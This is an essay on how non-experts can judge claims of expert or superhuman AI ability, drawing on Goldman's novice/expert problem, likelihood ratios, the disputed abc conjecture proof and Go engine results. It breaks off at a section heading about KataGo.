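# Judging claims of expert and superhuman AI ability without sharing the expertise

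## The problem of judging an expert one cannot follow

People who lack training in a subject often have to decide whether someone else has mastered it. Patients do this with doctors, jurors with expert witnesses, and now many people with AI systems. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman recalls in *Experts* (2001) that Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

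Suppose that a town council must decide whether to reopen an old suspension bridge to lorries. A company's AI system has gone through the drawings and sensor readings and concluded that the bridge is good for another twenty years, and the company says that its system outperforms experienced bridge engineers. The council asks two engineers. One accepts the conclusion; the other thinks that the system has misjudged the corrosion in the cables. None of the councillors can follow the calculations on either side. They are outsiders, people who must judge a claim in a field without the knowledge to follow the reasoning behind it. What they have to fear is an overclaim, a statement that credits the system with more ability, novelty or generality than the evidence supports. (Undue suspicion would cost them too, since the bridge would stay shut for nothing.)

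People can easily confuse three questions: whether the system is right about this bridge, whether it would be right about the next one, which may be made of stone, and whether it does better than engineers.

A right answer does not show whether the ability behind it extends to other questions. Grundmann, in *Experts* (the handbook chapter, not Goldman's paper), imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend who immediately answers whatever he asks. Max's mathematical beliefs are nearly all true, so he is a reasonable person to ask if one only wants a correct answer. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence himself, and his record does not show how he would do if the friend stopped replying. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* draws a related distinction between being an expert in a field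 and having authority on one particular question within it. Whether a system beats human engineers depends on the human baseline, meaning the people it is compared with and the conditions they worked under. A system could be right about 95% of bridges and still do worse than a careful engineer who has a week to spare.

The councillors can look at the answer or at its source. A direct check tests the answer by an outcome, a calculation or a formal proof. For example, they could park loaded lorries on the bridge and measure how far it sags, though they would learn little about how it will perform in its twentieth year. Indirect evidence concerns the source, such as its track record and credentials, who profits if people believe it, and whether other experts agree. Outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect evidence, and most of the philosophical argument is about how much they can learn from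 it.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks whether a novice who lacks the time, money or talent to become an expert can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other, and on what basis. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that the layperson lacks those reasons, but argues that the trust need not be blind, because the layperson can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The driver no longer has good reason to believe the descriptions, despite having learned nothing about the cars that went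 by.

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge, and exoteric statements, whose truth the novice can. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. When Goldman was writing in 2000, the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 was esoteric, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to say whether it is true. A tool can also make a statement exoteric. In *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, Herrmann (2022) imagines a novice watching two mathematicians write out answers to a problem that she cannot solve. If she has a reliable computer that checks answers, the answers become exoteric for her, although she understands the mathematics no better.

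Goldman then lists five sources a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who assess experts, including whoever awards their degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice mostly cannot assess the experts' arguments, because judging the premises and how strongly they support the conclusion takes expertise. But a novice can observe how the debate goes. If one engineer has a rebuttal to every point and the other never manages one, Goldman takes this "dialectical superiority" as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater expertise. He also mentions quick and smooth replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Grundmann gives debating performance no substantial weight, because a quack may do as well as a real expert, and an outsider who tries to count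 only the *good* objections needs expertise to identify them. Debating performance is an even weaker sign with AI systems, because a language model replies fluently within seconds whether it is right or wrong.

Credentials are easier to look up. But a credential rests on agreement between the certifier and the person certified, so it is only as good as the certifier, and the novice has to decide which certifiers to trust. Credentials also reflect past work. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

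Experts' interests are often the most accessible evidence for an outsider. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. But both sides of a dispute often have something to gain, and a bias shared by a whole field is nearly invisible from outside it. For AI, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly grade their own work and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests. The paper also proposes its own evaluation system, so this argument comes from an interested party too.

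Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. An outsider who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can see that it runs again after the repair, and someone who repeatedly makes such repairs must know something. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from. Once outsiders have confirmed a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for.

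The weakness of relying on track records is that they are often missing. Jurors cannot look up how an expert witness did in the past. Grundmann adds that disciplines such as history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions that events could confirm, and that even where predictions exist, laypeople often cannot understand the results. Theorists have also proved results about when an ignorant forecaster can pass a forecasting test.

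Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out an argument from track records for deferring to AI systems whose reasoning non-experts cannot grasp, and finds it particularly compelling where a layperson has no prior beliefs to rely on. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that an AI system need not be an expert to be a source of authority, and that it may count as both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lange also points out that AI systems can improve much faster than human experts, who build up their expertise over many years. The track record that an outsider can inspect will therefore often belong to an older version of the system than the one on offer.

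### When agreement adds nothing

The remaining source is the number of experts on each side, and here Goldman has a proof. Write H for the disputed claim, say that the cables are sound, and let X be an expert who believes H. How far X's belief should move the novice depends on a quotient:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If X believes 80% of the true claims of this kind and 20% of the false ones, the quotient is 4. Now a second expert, Y, also comes out for H. To get the quotient for the two beliefs together, one multiplies the 4 by a further factor:

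P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and works independently, the factor is 4 and the total is 16. If Y is instead a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the total stays at 4, even with ten thousand such disciples. The same happens if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as it is 40% whether H is true or false, because the factor is then 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

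A second expert's agreement with a first is evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert might have run a separate experiment, or might have heard the first's reasons, looked hard for flaws, and been willing to disagree if there were any. Scientists who criticise each other's work plausibly meet this condition to some degree. But people in one field also share teachers and textbooks, which makes them less independent. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and fairly independent experts can outweigh a larger one. For example, if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists.

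In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that a non-independent opinion adds nothing, saying the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady agrees that it is often a bad idea to go by how many experts hold a view, and this is the point that matters for the councillors. If both of their engineers had approved the bridge after reading the same summary from the company, the council would have something close to one opinion.

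AI systems can produce this kind of agreement on a large scale. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines teams of AI models in which each model plays a medical role and one of them makes the decision. The audit looks for failures such as the deciding model accepting "the radiologist sees a mass" as fact without inspecting the image, or preferring an opinion because it is longer or has more jargon. When this happens, all five models on a panel may agree even though only one of them has read the scan.

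### Does it take expertise to use the criteria?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's criteria pick out the right features. But Levy argues that outsiders cannot apply them well when they need them, because doing so already takes expertise.

Independence is the clearest case. Scientists routinely depend on one another when they divide up laboratory work, rely on co-authors whose part they could not repeat, and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. Some of this dependence is healthy and some may be groupthink, and the healthy amount differs from field to field, so an outsider cannot tell whether a dissenter is right to call a consensus mere herding. Track records are little better on Levy's account. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake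 pads, but not that the car needed them. Each side can also accuse the other of being swayed by its interests, since mainstream scientists, too, depend on grants and care about prestige. Both sides can also point to credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of campaigns to spread doubt about established science.

Levy argues that people who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities trusts the people to whom universities give degrees. Someone who trusts a bad source extends that trust just as conscientiously and ends up trusting the wrong people. Levy compares an outsider who tries to do more than extend trust to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who pronounces on somebody else's field. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices are unlikely to do better.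 When trade expanded beyond people who knew each other, trade associations and stock exchanges developed to vouch for strangers, and Levy proposes similar institutions for knowledge as a remedy.

This is a strong argument about a particular kind of dispute. Levy's main examples are climate change and the pandemic, where capable people have worked for years to make the wrong side look respectable. Levy concedes that outsiders can sometimes read a track record perfectly well, and adds that disputes of that sort tend not to last. A new claim about an AI system has not been through any such filter. There may be a simple check that would settle it and that nobody has yet run. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the judge can build on whatever the rivals agree about. (Even that presupposes rivals who understand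 each other, which was not so with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, where the experts did not share a framework.)

Grundmann would have the outsider start from science as an institution. As long as it selects its members by training, open competition and criticism, they count as experts in a minimal sense, and the outsider should follow their consensus. Levy could fairly reply that this is still trust extended from a trusted source. Grundmann's approach also helps little with a company's AI system that has come through no such selection. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (2024) suggests looking at the field, which is easier to assess. Real expertise develops where people get continuous, fast and accurate feedback over long practice. A councillor can ask how soon a bridge engineer learns that a twenty-year forecast was wrong. Because that feedback comes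 so late, the councillor has reason to doubt any twenty-year forecast, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

Herrmann, writing two years before Levy, offers a way to avoid choosing between experts. The outsider averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to those who have done well. In the version Herrmann describes in most detail, each expert has a running total of losses, L, which grows with every bad prediction, and a weight of e^(−ηL), where η sets how sharply the weight falls as losses grow. With η at 1, an expert with total losses of 2 gets about twenty times the weight of one with losses of 5. After T rounds with M experts, the outsider's average loss is guaranteed to exceed that of the best expert by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T), for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary has chosen. Four times as many rounds halve this limit, and going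 from ten experts to a hundred raises it by only about 40%.

This guarantee requires no understanding of the field. It does require a long series of predictions whose outcomes the outsider can verify, so it doesn't apply to a single bridge. It also ensures only that the outsider will do nearly as well as the best expert in the pool, so if all the experts are bad, the outsider will be bad too.

Even complete track records can become a poorer guide to expertise when people defer to whoever has the best ones. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and updates on the result, some with more error than others, and everyone can see everyone else's complete record of predictions. When the scientists rate each other but form their beliefs alone, those with the highest standing come to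 be the accurate ones. When they also move their beliefs toward those of the top performers, average accuracy falls, and standing becomes a much poorer guide to who is right. This happens because the best records after a few tosses are partly due to luck, yet everyone moves toward the beliefs of the scientists who hold them. By the time the records reflect accuracy, the scientists' opinions are too similar for the records to tell them apart. Making the scientists wait until the 51st round before listening to anyone improved accuracy greatly.

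Unlike outsiders, the scientists in Huang's model collect their own evidence. Huang also reports that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which trust builds up slowly, gave much more optimistic results. The warning about short records still seems to apply whenever people defer to someone else's judgment, and a newly released AI system has a short record by definition.

### The likelihood ratio

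Goldman's quotient is more commonly called the likelihood ratio, and it applies to any check, not only to expert opinions. For claims of ability, it is the rate at which genuine claims pass the check divided by the rate at which overclaims pass. Multiplying the odds that a claim is genuine before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it passes.

Take a claim with a 20% chance of being genuine. The odds are 1 to 4. A check that 90% of genuine claims pass, and 30% of overclaims, has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4, which is a chance of 43%. If only 1% of overclaims get through, the ratio is 90, the odds become 90 to 4, and the chance is 96%. The same sums come out more plainly for a batch of 1,000 such claims, of which 200 are genuine and 800 are overclaims:

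| Share that pass the check | Genuine claims that pass | Overclaims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a claim which passes is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of genuine claims, 30% of overclaims | 180 | 240 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% of genuine claims, 1% of overclaims | 180 | 8 | 90 | 96% |

Genuine claims pass both checks equally often. The checks differ only in how many overclaims pass, which announcements of impressive results tend to leave out. Failing either check is about equally strong evidence against a claim. A claim that fails the lax check has a 3% chance of being genuine, compared with 2% for one that fails the strict check.

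Four independent weak checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 81, which is nearly as good as the strict check alone. If the four checks only duplicate one another, the chance stays at 43%, the same as after one check.

The cancer-drug figures show how low a likelihood ratio can go. Suppose the nonprofit studies were right that 38 in every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and the companies studied drugs of the same quality. The companies' studies reached an unfavourable conclusion on 5 in 100, so at least 33 of the 38 poor drugs did not receive one. Even if every good drug also avoided an unfavourable conclusion, the ratio would be no more than about 1.15. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about a drug's quality from the fact that a company's study did not reach an unfavourable conclusion.

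A check has a different likelihood ratio for each of the three questions about the bridge. The test with loaded lorries has a high ratio for whether the bridge can bear traffic this week, but a low one for whether the system outperforms engineers, since a mediocre system would also have approved a sound bridge. In real cases, outsiders aren't given figures like the 30% and the 1%. Someone has to estimate how often an overclaim would have passed, and Levy's objection applies to that estimate too. But the estimate often depends on facts an outsider can find out, such as who chose the test, whether the system could have seen the answers beforehand, and how many failed attempts went unreported. With that caution, the likelihood ratio can be used to compare the cases that follow, which range from a disputed proof in number theory to medical diagnosis.

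## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture: experts who do not share a framework

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted on his website four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Fourteen years later, mathematicians still disagree about whether they do. The case is a baseline for the later ones because it involves no AI system, both sides include eminent mathematicians, and an outsider still has great trouble telling who is right.

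The conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985, is about sums a + b = c in which the three whole numbers have no common factor. Take the different primes that divide a, b or c, count each of them once, and call their product d. Usually d is much larger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17 the primes are 2, 3 and 17, so d is 102. Now and then d is smaller: for 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and d is only 30. Infinitely many sums behave like this second one. The conjecture is that only finitely many still do if one raises the bar even slightly. In the form that *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) gives, for every ε > 0 there are only finitely many triples with

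c > d^(1+ε)

With ε at 0.1, the threshold for 5 + 27 = 32 rises from 30 to about 42, so 32 no longer exceeds it. The sum 1 + 8 = 9 still exceeds its threshold, because d is 6 and 6^1.1 is about 7.2.

Many results in number theory would follow from the conjecture, including theorems of Roth and Faltings that mathematicians first proved by other means. But no calculation can confirm it, since there are infinitely many sums to try, and finding another exception wouldn't refute it, since it allows any finite number of them. An outsider therefore can't settle the question with a fast computer and has to depend on the proof.

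### From four papers to a stalemate

Mochizuki's claimed proof rests on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which grew out of anabelian geometry. That field studies how much of a geometric object one can reconstruct from groups that record its symmetries. Fesenko (2016), in *Fukugen*, described Mochizuki as a leading figure in the field and conceded that the papers had been challenging to study. Three months after the papers appeared, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, maintained that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can convince other mathematicians, and that the author is responsible for convincing them.

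In 2015 a workshop in Oxford brought together arithmetic geometers who were new to the theory. It produced no breakthrough, but after Brian Conrad wrote an account of it, three people independently emailed him about a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. In December 2017 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn raised the same gap publicly in a blog comment. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt went to Kyoto for six days of discussion, mostly about that corollary, with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Neither side persuaded the other. Scholze and Stix then released a manuscript, "Why abc is still a conjecture", and Mochizuki released replies saying they had misunderstood the theory.

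A journal of Mochizuki's own institute announced in 2020 that it would publish the papers, and did so in 2021. Scholze told *Nature* that his judgement had not changed. Mochizuki called the critics the "redundant copies school" in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021). Joshi argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that the published proof is incomplete, that the objections to it are also wrong, and that Joshi's own papers supply what is missing. Peter Woit, who has blogged about the dispute for years, reports in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts this.

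The newest attempt to end the stalemate uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Project LANA, based at Japan's ZEN University, worked on IUT in private for more than a year and a half before going public in March 2026. Its five core members include Hoshi, from Mochizuki's side, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a celebrated Lean project. In July the group issued an interim report. According to ZEN University's summary, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project suspends judgement on whether Mochizuki has a proof, and many of its members still cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

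### The step nobody can agree on

Mochizuki (2026) gives a simplified picture of the idea in *On the Formalization of IUT*. He matches each number in one copy of a number system with its Nth power in a second copy. The matching preserves multiplication but not addition. With squares, 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 9 × 25 = 225, which is true, but 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 9 + 25 = 64, which is false.

The proof aims to limit a quantity called the height, h, which is roughly the logarithm of the size of the numbers involved. Raising a number to the Nth power multiplies its logarithm by N. Mochizuki claims to be able to describe both copies inside one "common container", using only the features that they share, at the cost of a small error e. If so, he can compare the height in one copy with the height in the other and find that multiplying by N made almost no difference:

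N × h ≤ h + e, and therefore h ≤ e ÷ (N − 1)

So the height cannot be large, and the abc conjecture follows. Theorem 3.11 is supposed to provide the container, and Corollary 3.12 the comparison.

Scholze and Stix say that the copies are identical and that labeling them differently changes nothing. Once the copies are treated as the same, they argue, the comparisons between them are inconsistent, like a set of exchange rates that lets someone change yen into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into yen, and end up with many times the original sum. Correcting the inconsistency introduces a factor so large that the final inequality is too weak to prove the conjecture. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and came away with grave doubts about the proof, offers another analogy in the discussion under Woit's post. He compares the proof to a faulty line of code split between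 two computers so that neither reports an error, and Scholze and Stix's approach to putting both halves on the same computer.

Mochizuki replies that it is a mistake to work inside a single number system. He agrees that doing so produces a conflict, but says that IUT doesn't do it. In his account, IUT starts from what the two copies have in common, their multiplication and their symmetry groups, and uses this to build a description that holds for both at once. He therefore thinks Scholze and Stix refuted a simplified theory of their own.

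LANA's members agree with parts of both accounts. Wolfgang Keller, a reader, quoted passages of their report under Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026). In these passages, they accept that the comparisons Scholze and Stix describe do not fit together and that repairing them would ruin the result. But they think Mochizuki's intended argument takes another route, which depends on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but that they have no proof of. Woit, who calls his view a non-expert's, concludes that there is a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix put it and that what the journal published is not a proof. Keller objects that LANA sees the difficulty differently.

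Woit and Keller are partly talking about different claims. One is that the published papers fail to prove the corollary. The other, which Scholze has also made, is that no argument along these lines could prove it. LANA's work is fairly strong evidence for the first claim, since a group that included one of the theory's main exponents spent more than a year and a half on it and most of them still could not find the argument. It is some evidence against the reason Scholze and Stix gave for the second claim.

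### Credentials, publication, numbers and testimony

An outsider who knows none of this mathematics could try Goldman's indirect sources of evidence, but credentials do not help much. Mochizuki was eminent before 2012, and Scholze holds a Fields Medal. Scholze has also shown that he is willing to expose his own work to a direct check. In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to check a difficult piece of it, and Commelin and Topaz's team completed the check in July 2022. This counts in his favour, but it has no bearing on whether he understood Mochizuki's proof.

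Publication counts in Mochizuki's favour, because a flawed proof of a famous conjecture would normally be caught and only rarely published. Referees approved the papers, and the journal requested final production corrections in September 2017, so its editors can hardly have been reacting to the public dispute. But Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, as *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes before concluding that the status of the proof is unclear. Woit's *Latest on abc*, written on the day of the 2020 announcement, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts stood by a public objection to it. To decide how much weight to give publication in this case, an outsider would need to know how the journal handles its own editor's papers and how the referees dealt with Corollary 3.12.

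Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most mathematicians think the conjecture is still open and the theory faulty, and that hardly any expert will now comment. But most of them have not read the papers. Kedlaya, a number theorist and core member of LANA, says in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that attempts to understand IUT stalled partly because people widely believed that Scholze and Stix had found a basic inconsistency. He thinks a miscommunication created that appearance. Someone who stopped reading because of the 2018 manuscript adds nothing to the evidence in it, just as ten thousand disciples who defer to their master add nothing to his evidence. The three emails to Conrad are much stronger evidence than the number of mathematicians who doubt the proof, because the senders found the same gap separately, two years before Scholze raised it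 in public.

People who spent years learning the theory also disagree about the proof. Several accept it, but Joshi believes it needed rebuilding. Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the step to LANA's other members, and says with evident regret that many of them still feel an "insurmountable wall" there.

### Who bothers to learn the theory

The testimony of people who have mastered IUT would be the best indirect evidence if they were a fair sample of capable mathematicians, but they probably aren't. Mochizuki once estimated that a reader could get a reasonably rigorous understanding of the theory in a little under half a year. *Redefining Revolutions* (2018) explains that few tried because many of the people who care most about the abc conjecture have the wrong background for IUT and could not expect six months or more of hard study to yield techniques for their own research. That much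 study makes sense mainly for someone who already thinks the theory is right or who works on anabelian geometry anyway.

Experts may also all agree because the doubters stopped reading. In an invented example, twenty mathematicians start the papers. If the proof is sound, ten finish and endorse it. If it has a gap, sixteen stop there, and the four most sympathetic read past it and endorse the proof. In both cases, everyone who has mastered the theory endorses the proof. An outsider who hears that all the experts agree therefore can't tell whether the proof is sound, and should ask how many people started.

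Mochizuki describes the same problem from his own position. He writes that nobody will study the papers seriously without some confidence that they are correct, and that nobody can get that confidence without studying them. He is right that this works against him too. The verdict of a sceptic who gives up after a week is also weak evidence.

LANA partly avoids the problem because its members committed to the study before they knew how it would end, did not all start from the same view, and reported being stuck. Their testimony is therefore better evidence than that of people who came forward only after they had been convinced or had given up.

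### Incommensurability

One possible explanation is that the two sides lack a shared framework. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that rival scientific theories can be "incommensurable". He borrowed the word from geometry, where no unit, however small, measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. Supporters of rival theories, Kuhn argued, can use the same words with different meanings, disagree about which problems matter, and apply different standards to solutions. For example, "mass" is always conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Evidence and argument still count, but neither side can simply prove the other wrong in terms that both accept.

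Some of this fits the dispute over Mochizuki's proof. Scholze and Stix regard treating identical copies as the same as a harmless simplification, while Mochizuki thinks it removes what makes the theory work. Each side thinks the other has missed something elementary. Mochizuki also insists that one has to learn IUT from within, which resembles Kuhn's claim that moving between such theories is more like learning a language than following a translation.

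But Kuhn's idea doesn't fit the centre of the dispute. Everyone accepts the same statement of the abc conjecture and agrees that each line of a proof must follow from earlier ones by ordinary logic. They also agree on which corollary is in dispute, whereas people divided by incommensurable theories should find it hard even to locate their disagreement. LANA's members learned a good deal of the theory's language from Hoshi and ended up with a precise condition that they could state but not prove. That looks more like a gap in the argument than a failure of translation, though they say themselves that they may still not have understood enough.

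### Talking like a physicist

If people can learn to talk in terms of a theory without being able to complete its proofs, an outsider should be careful about treating fluent talk as a sign of ability. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise* from *interactional expertise*. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as proving its theorems or building its instruments. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work as a specialist would, which people acquire by spending a long time with specialists. A good science journalist or laboratory manager may have a lot of interactional expertise and little contributory expertise.

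Collins tested the distinction on himself. He was a sociologist who had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s but could not do their research. In an experiment he reported with Evans and colleagues in 2006, a physicist from the field set seven questions. One asked whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles swell and shrink without changing its shape. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers, and nine researchers in the field read both sets and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose Collins.

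The team called the method an imitation game, after Alan Turing's proposal for testing machines, and also tried it on other groups. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, passed rather well as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who have rarely been among those who have it, did badly at pretending to have it. So the game can expose an impostor who has not been immersed in the conversation of the group being imitated.

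The gravitational-wave test was small, with one impostor and seven questions, and Collins had prepared for some thirty years. Still, the judges were specialists, unlike an outsider, and none of the nine picked the right person. Good answers were evidence that someone knew the field, since somebody who had never met a physicist would have failed, but they had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that someone could do physics, because the person who could and the person who couldn't did equally well.

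Language models learn from specialists' writing, which is a kind of immersion in the talk of every field. A physicist who questions a model for an hour and finds no fault in its answers has therefore mostly tested whether it can talk about physics, as Collins could. To find out whether it can do physics, the physicist has to give it physics work to do. Similarly, Hoshi and Mochizuki's fluency in IUT doesn't show that the proof is correct, because they would be equally fluent if Corollary 3.12 had a gap in it.

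### What would settle it for an outsider

A complete proof of the abc conjecture in Lean would settle the matter. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so number theorists on either side could confirm that the computer had checked the right statement without agreeing about labels and copies. Timothy Chow, a mathematician commenting under Woit's post, points out that if Mochizuki's argument is correct and uses only standard foundations, anyone who understands both the argument and Lean could produce such a proof.

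Mochizuki now says he wants this too, though he values Lean more for communicating the theory than for verifying it. His 2026 report sets out five stages, beginning with the inference from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. By then his group had written skeleton code for the last part of that inference, which starts from an intermediate result, "3.11.5", that the original papers never state. He said the code recorded the logic in a form nobody could deny, but it was not yet ready for release. Three months later, many of LANA's members still found the inference unclear. Partial code could leave the dispute unresolved, because a computer will accept a correct derivation from an unproved assumption.

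A failure to produce a Lean proof would be harder to interpret. Chow notes that a claimant can always blame the people doing the formalisation, or the software. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture would rule that out, and hardly anyone expects one. But the excuse gets weaker as long, correct proofs become easier to formalise, and an outsider can then infer more from a failure to formalise this one. Other mathematicians completed a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) followed in October. That project worked from a detailed 2007 monograph, and IUT's critics would say that Corollary 3.12 lacks such a detailed account.

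Until then, an outsider could watch for someone changing sides. Kedlaya has promised that if LANA reaches a positive conclusion, he will use "social capital" to bring it to mainstream number theorists. If he, Commelin and Topaz announced that they could now prove the step, or if Hoshi announced that he could not, that would be stronger evidence than another statement from anyone who has held the same view since 2018.

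## Go and chess programs: judging by results

Chess and Go players settle most arguments about who is better by playing. Someone who knows only the rules can recognise a checkmate or count who has surrounded more territory, so the result is exoteric in Goldman's sense even when every move that led to it is esoteric. A strong opponent does much of the checking by looking for the flaw in each move and trying to punish it, so a spectator only has to see who won.

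Expert opinion of a program's moves is a poorer guide than its results. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure the progress of chess programs and asks grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won games. Ten years later, their grades would have been meaningless. Games between programs gave a usable ranking throughout.

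### Elo ratings

The usual way to turn results into a measure of strength is the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating, R. When A plays B, A's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 2,800 and B 2,400, the exponent is −1, so E is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, and A should score about 91 points in 100 games. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected score. If the multiplier is 20, A gains about 2 points for beating B and loses about 18 for losing to B, so a rating that is too high soon falls.

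A few games are weaker evidence of a player's strength than people tend to assume. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. A player 400 Elo points stronger than his opponent would win at least four games out of five 93% of the time, and an equal player would do so 19% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.

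Ratings also stop being informative when one side always wins. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker player expects one point from 100 games. Beyond that, games against humans can hardly distinguish a somewhat better program from an enormously better one. Rating programs against each other avoids this problem but can skew the ratings. The public training site for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, warns that its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

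A handicap can also measure a large gap in ability. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in which he started with two extra stones, a lead worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, but won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought that a single win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. His caution was justified, because a player who wins only 30% of such games would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when behind, which a player giving a handicap may need to do. The match therefore tested KataGo's skill at giving a handicap as well as its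 general strength at Go.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 in a mostly open area on the right side of the board. One of the English-language commentators called it very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and then kept calling it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and move 37 became the standard example of a machine finding something that experts had missed.

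AlphaGo's win showed that its 37th move was not a blunder bad enough to lose the game against Lee, but very little about whether the move was brilliant. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 90% of the time after a brilliant 37th move and 88% of the time after an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio of the win is then 90 ÷ 88, or 1.02. Detecting a difference that small would require playing out the position several thousand times with each move.

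A page by Google Arts & Culture quotes the claim that move 37 "turned out to be the critical move" in the win. But Lee said after the game that he had not felt ahead at any point, according to the Future of Life Institute. If he was already behind by move 36, move 37 did not decide the game. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally quite difficult to tell which moves in Go are decisive.

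Lee's one win, in the fourth game, shows that a move can also win without being sound. Professionals called his 78th move "God's Touch", but it won because AlphaGo answered it badly. Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match, went over the game carefully and became convinced that the move did not work, as Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*.

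Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move in its first game against Shin was one that humans rarely play. Shin thought the move might have cost KataGo about a point, but it also made his month of preparation useless, and he lost. So even the loser of a game may be right that a particular move was a mistake.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

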